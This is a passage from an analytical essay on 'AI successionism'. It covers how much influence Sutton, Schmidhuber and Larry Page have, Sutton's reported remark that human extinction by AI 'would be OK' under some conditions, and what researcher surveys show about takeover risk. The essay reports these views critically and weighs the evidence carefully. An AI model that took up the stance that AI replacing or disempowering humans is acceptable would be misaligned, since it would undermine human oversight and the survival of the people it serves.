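These three people are famous enough to be asked about their worries about AI, but a former student who agreed with Sutton might never have said so in public. The Alberta Plan, which Bowling and Pilarski wrote with Sutton, expresses a mild version of his optimism, so his views do sometimes spread. But some well-known people who welcome succession plainly got the idea elsewhere. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.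 Page was not a student of Sutton or Schmidhuber. He and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, so he has more resources than Sutton to bring about the succession they both welcome.

Something similar has happened to Schmidhuber's favourite subject, AI that improves itself. Large companies now take it seriously, but the people involved are often alarmed by it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable coding and research systems increasingly for their own use. The sample is small, and the researchers may have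 agreed to talk because the subject already concerned them. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the whole field, but they do show that researchers can take up a programme like Schmidhuber's and still fear where it leads.

### Official posts

Sutton advises Amii, teaches at the University of Alberta and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which the Canadian government funds through its national AI strategy. The chair supports research and gives him no power over policy, though a minister who wanted an expert opinion would know of him.

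The same minister would hear very different advice elsewhere. The Canadian strategy supports three institutes: Amii; Mila in Montreal, which Yoshua Bengio founded; and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton helped found. Bengio and Hinton both think AI might kill everyone. Bengio has also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 countries backed, and Sutton has no comparable role. If Canadian politicians are ignoring the dangers of AI, it probably isn't because Sutton persuaded them to.

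Schmidhuber directs the AI initiative at KAUST, a university with generous Saudi funding. According to his biography there, he is also "advising various governments on AI strategies". It doesn't name the governments or describe his advice, so this could mean anything from regular consultation to a few speeches. The biography still lists him as chief scientist of NNAISENSE, aiming at "the first practical general purpose AI", so it may be out of date on other points too.

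The EU's AI Act is the policy that Schmidhuber is most likely to have influenced. In April 2023 he backed LAION's open letter defending open-source research, and the final law exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. But companies, universities and several governments wanted the same thing, and the law would probably have looked much the same without him. The exemption also has nothing to do with AI succession.

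### Publicity

Sutton's opinions about succession reached a much larger audience in October 2025, when David A. Price wrote about them in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Price was already familiar with optimists, who thought people could align AI with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted to stop and wait. He called a third group, who didn't see why the others were worried, the "Cheerful Apocalyptics".

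Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes long extracts with some of Sutton's plainest statements on the subject. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that nothing was sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

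Sutton's statement was conditional, and he didn't say that people are holding the universe back. But it is very different from assuring investors that the world would become more exciting for humans. He was willing to imagine circumstances in which human extinction would be acceptable, and he didn't say who would judge whether they had arrived.

This kind of publicity doesn't necessarily win converts, and Sutton's frankness may have recruited more opponents of succession than supporters. Most people have never thought about succession, and many who learn about it from an article like Price's will be appalled. One Slashdot reader suggested that such researchers deserved a Darwin Award, the joke prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool, instead of a Turing Award.

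He is probably more persuasive when he criticises language models. Ineffable and Yann LeCun's company AMI, which share many of his doubts, have raised $2.13 billion between them. That is a lot for new companies and suggests that some investors take those doubts seriously, but it is only about 0.3 per cent of what the four giants planned to spend in 2026.

### How many researchers agree

Price called the view a "niche position" with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him that few people hold it, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier also said that AI researchers regularly discussed such sentiments at dinners and parties. Both claims could be true if a few people talk about the view a lot, or if many people enjoy discussing an outrageous idea that they don't believe.

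Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, by contrast, calls such views "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". It is an opinion piece by an opponent, and it counts anyone who would like "posthuman" beings of some kind to replace us, which might include people who mainly want to upgrade themselves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit, also an opponent, thinks that people who build AI justify their work with successionism less often than with other arguments, such as that it is better for the good guys to get there first.

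*Reframing AI Loss of Control* says such ideas have "gradually gained momentum", but cites only one article to support this. The movement's organisers don't claim that most people agree with them. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about worthy successors to humanity. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

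Large surveys should be better evidence than anecdotes. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys that the project has run since 2016, all of researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest, which 2,778 people answered in 2023. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

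The survey shows that many researchers don't share Schmidhuber's confidence that there is nothing to worry about, but not how many share his or Sutton's approval of succession. The question was only about how likely the outcome was, so a respondent who answered 50 per cent could have dreaded it or welcomed it. The question also combined extinction with loss of power, which someone who favours succession would want to keep separate.

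Inferring approval from respondents' other answers would be a very unreliable way to count successionists. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad the effects of advanced AI would be. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to humanity permanently losing power but only a 3 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome may think that losing power could turn out well. But they might equally have had different time periods in mind, or have answered two awkward questions in a hurry.

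The sample is another problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and about 14 per cent replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. If others refused for the same reason, the survey may have missed people who think, as Sutton does, that the fear of AI is overblown, and so may exaggerate how worried researchers are.

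A separate survey by University College London reached 4,260 researchers, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). It took place in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length became common. The survey was about AI's effects on society in general, so a researcher who expects AI to do more good than harm may be thinking of better medicine rather than AI succession.

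None of these surveys seems to have included a question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to take over the leading role from humans, and if so, on what conditions, though the answers would be easy to collect. If 2 per cent of the 2023 respondents had said yes without conditions, there would have been about 56 of them, enough to ask what they were working on and whether they had read Sutton or Schmidhuber.
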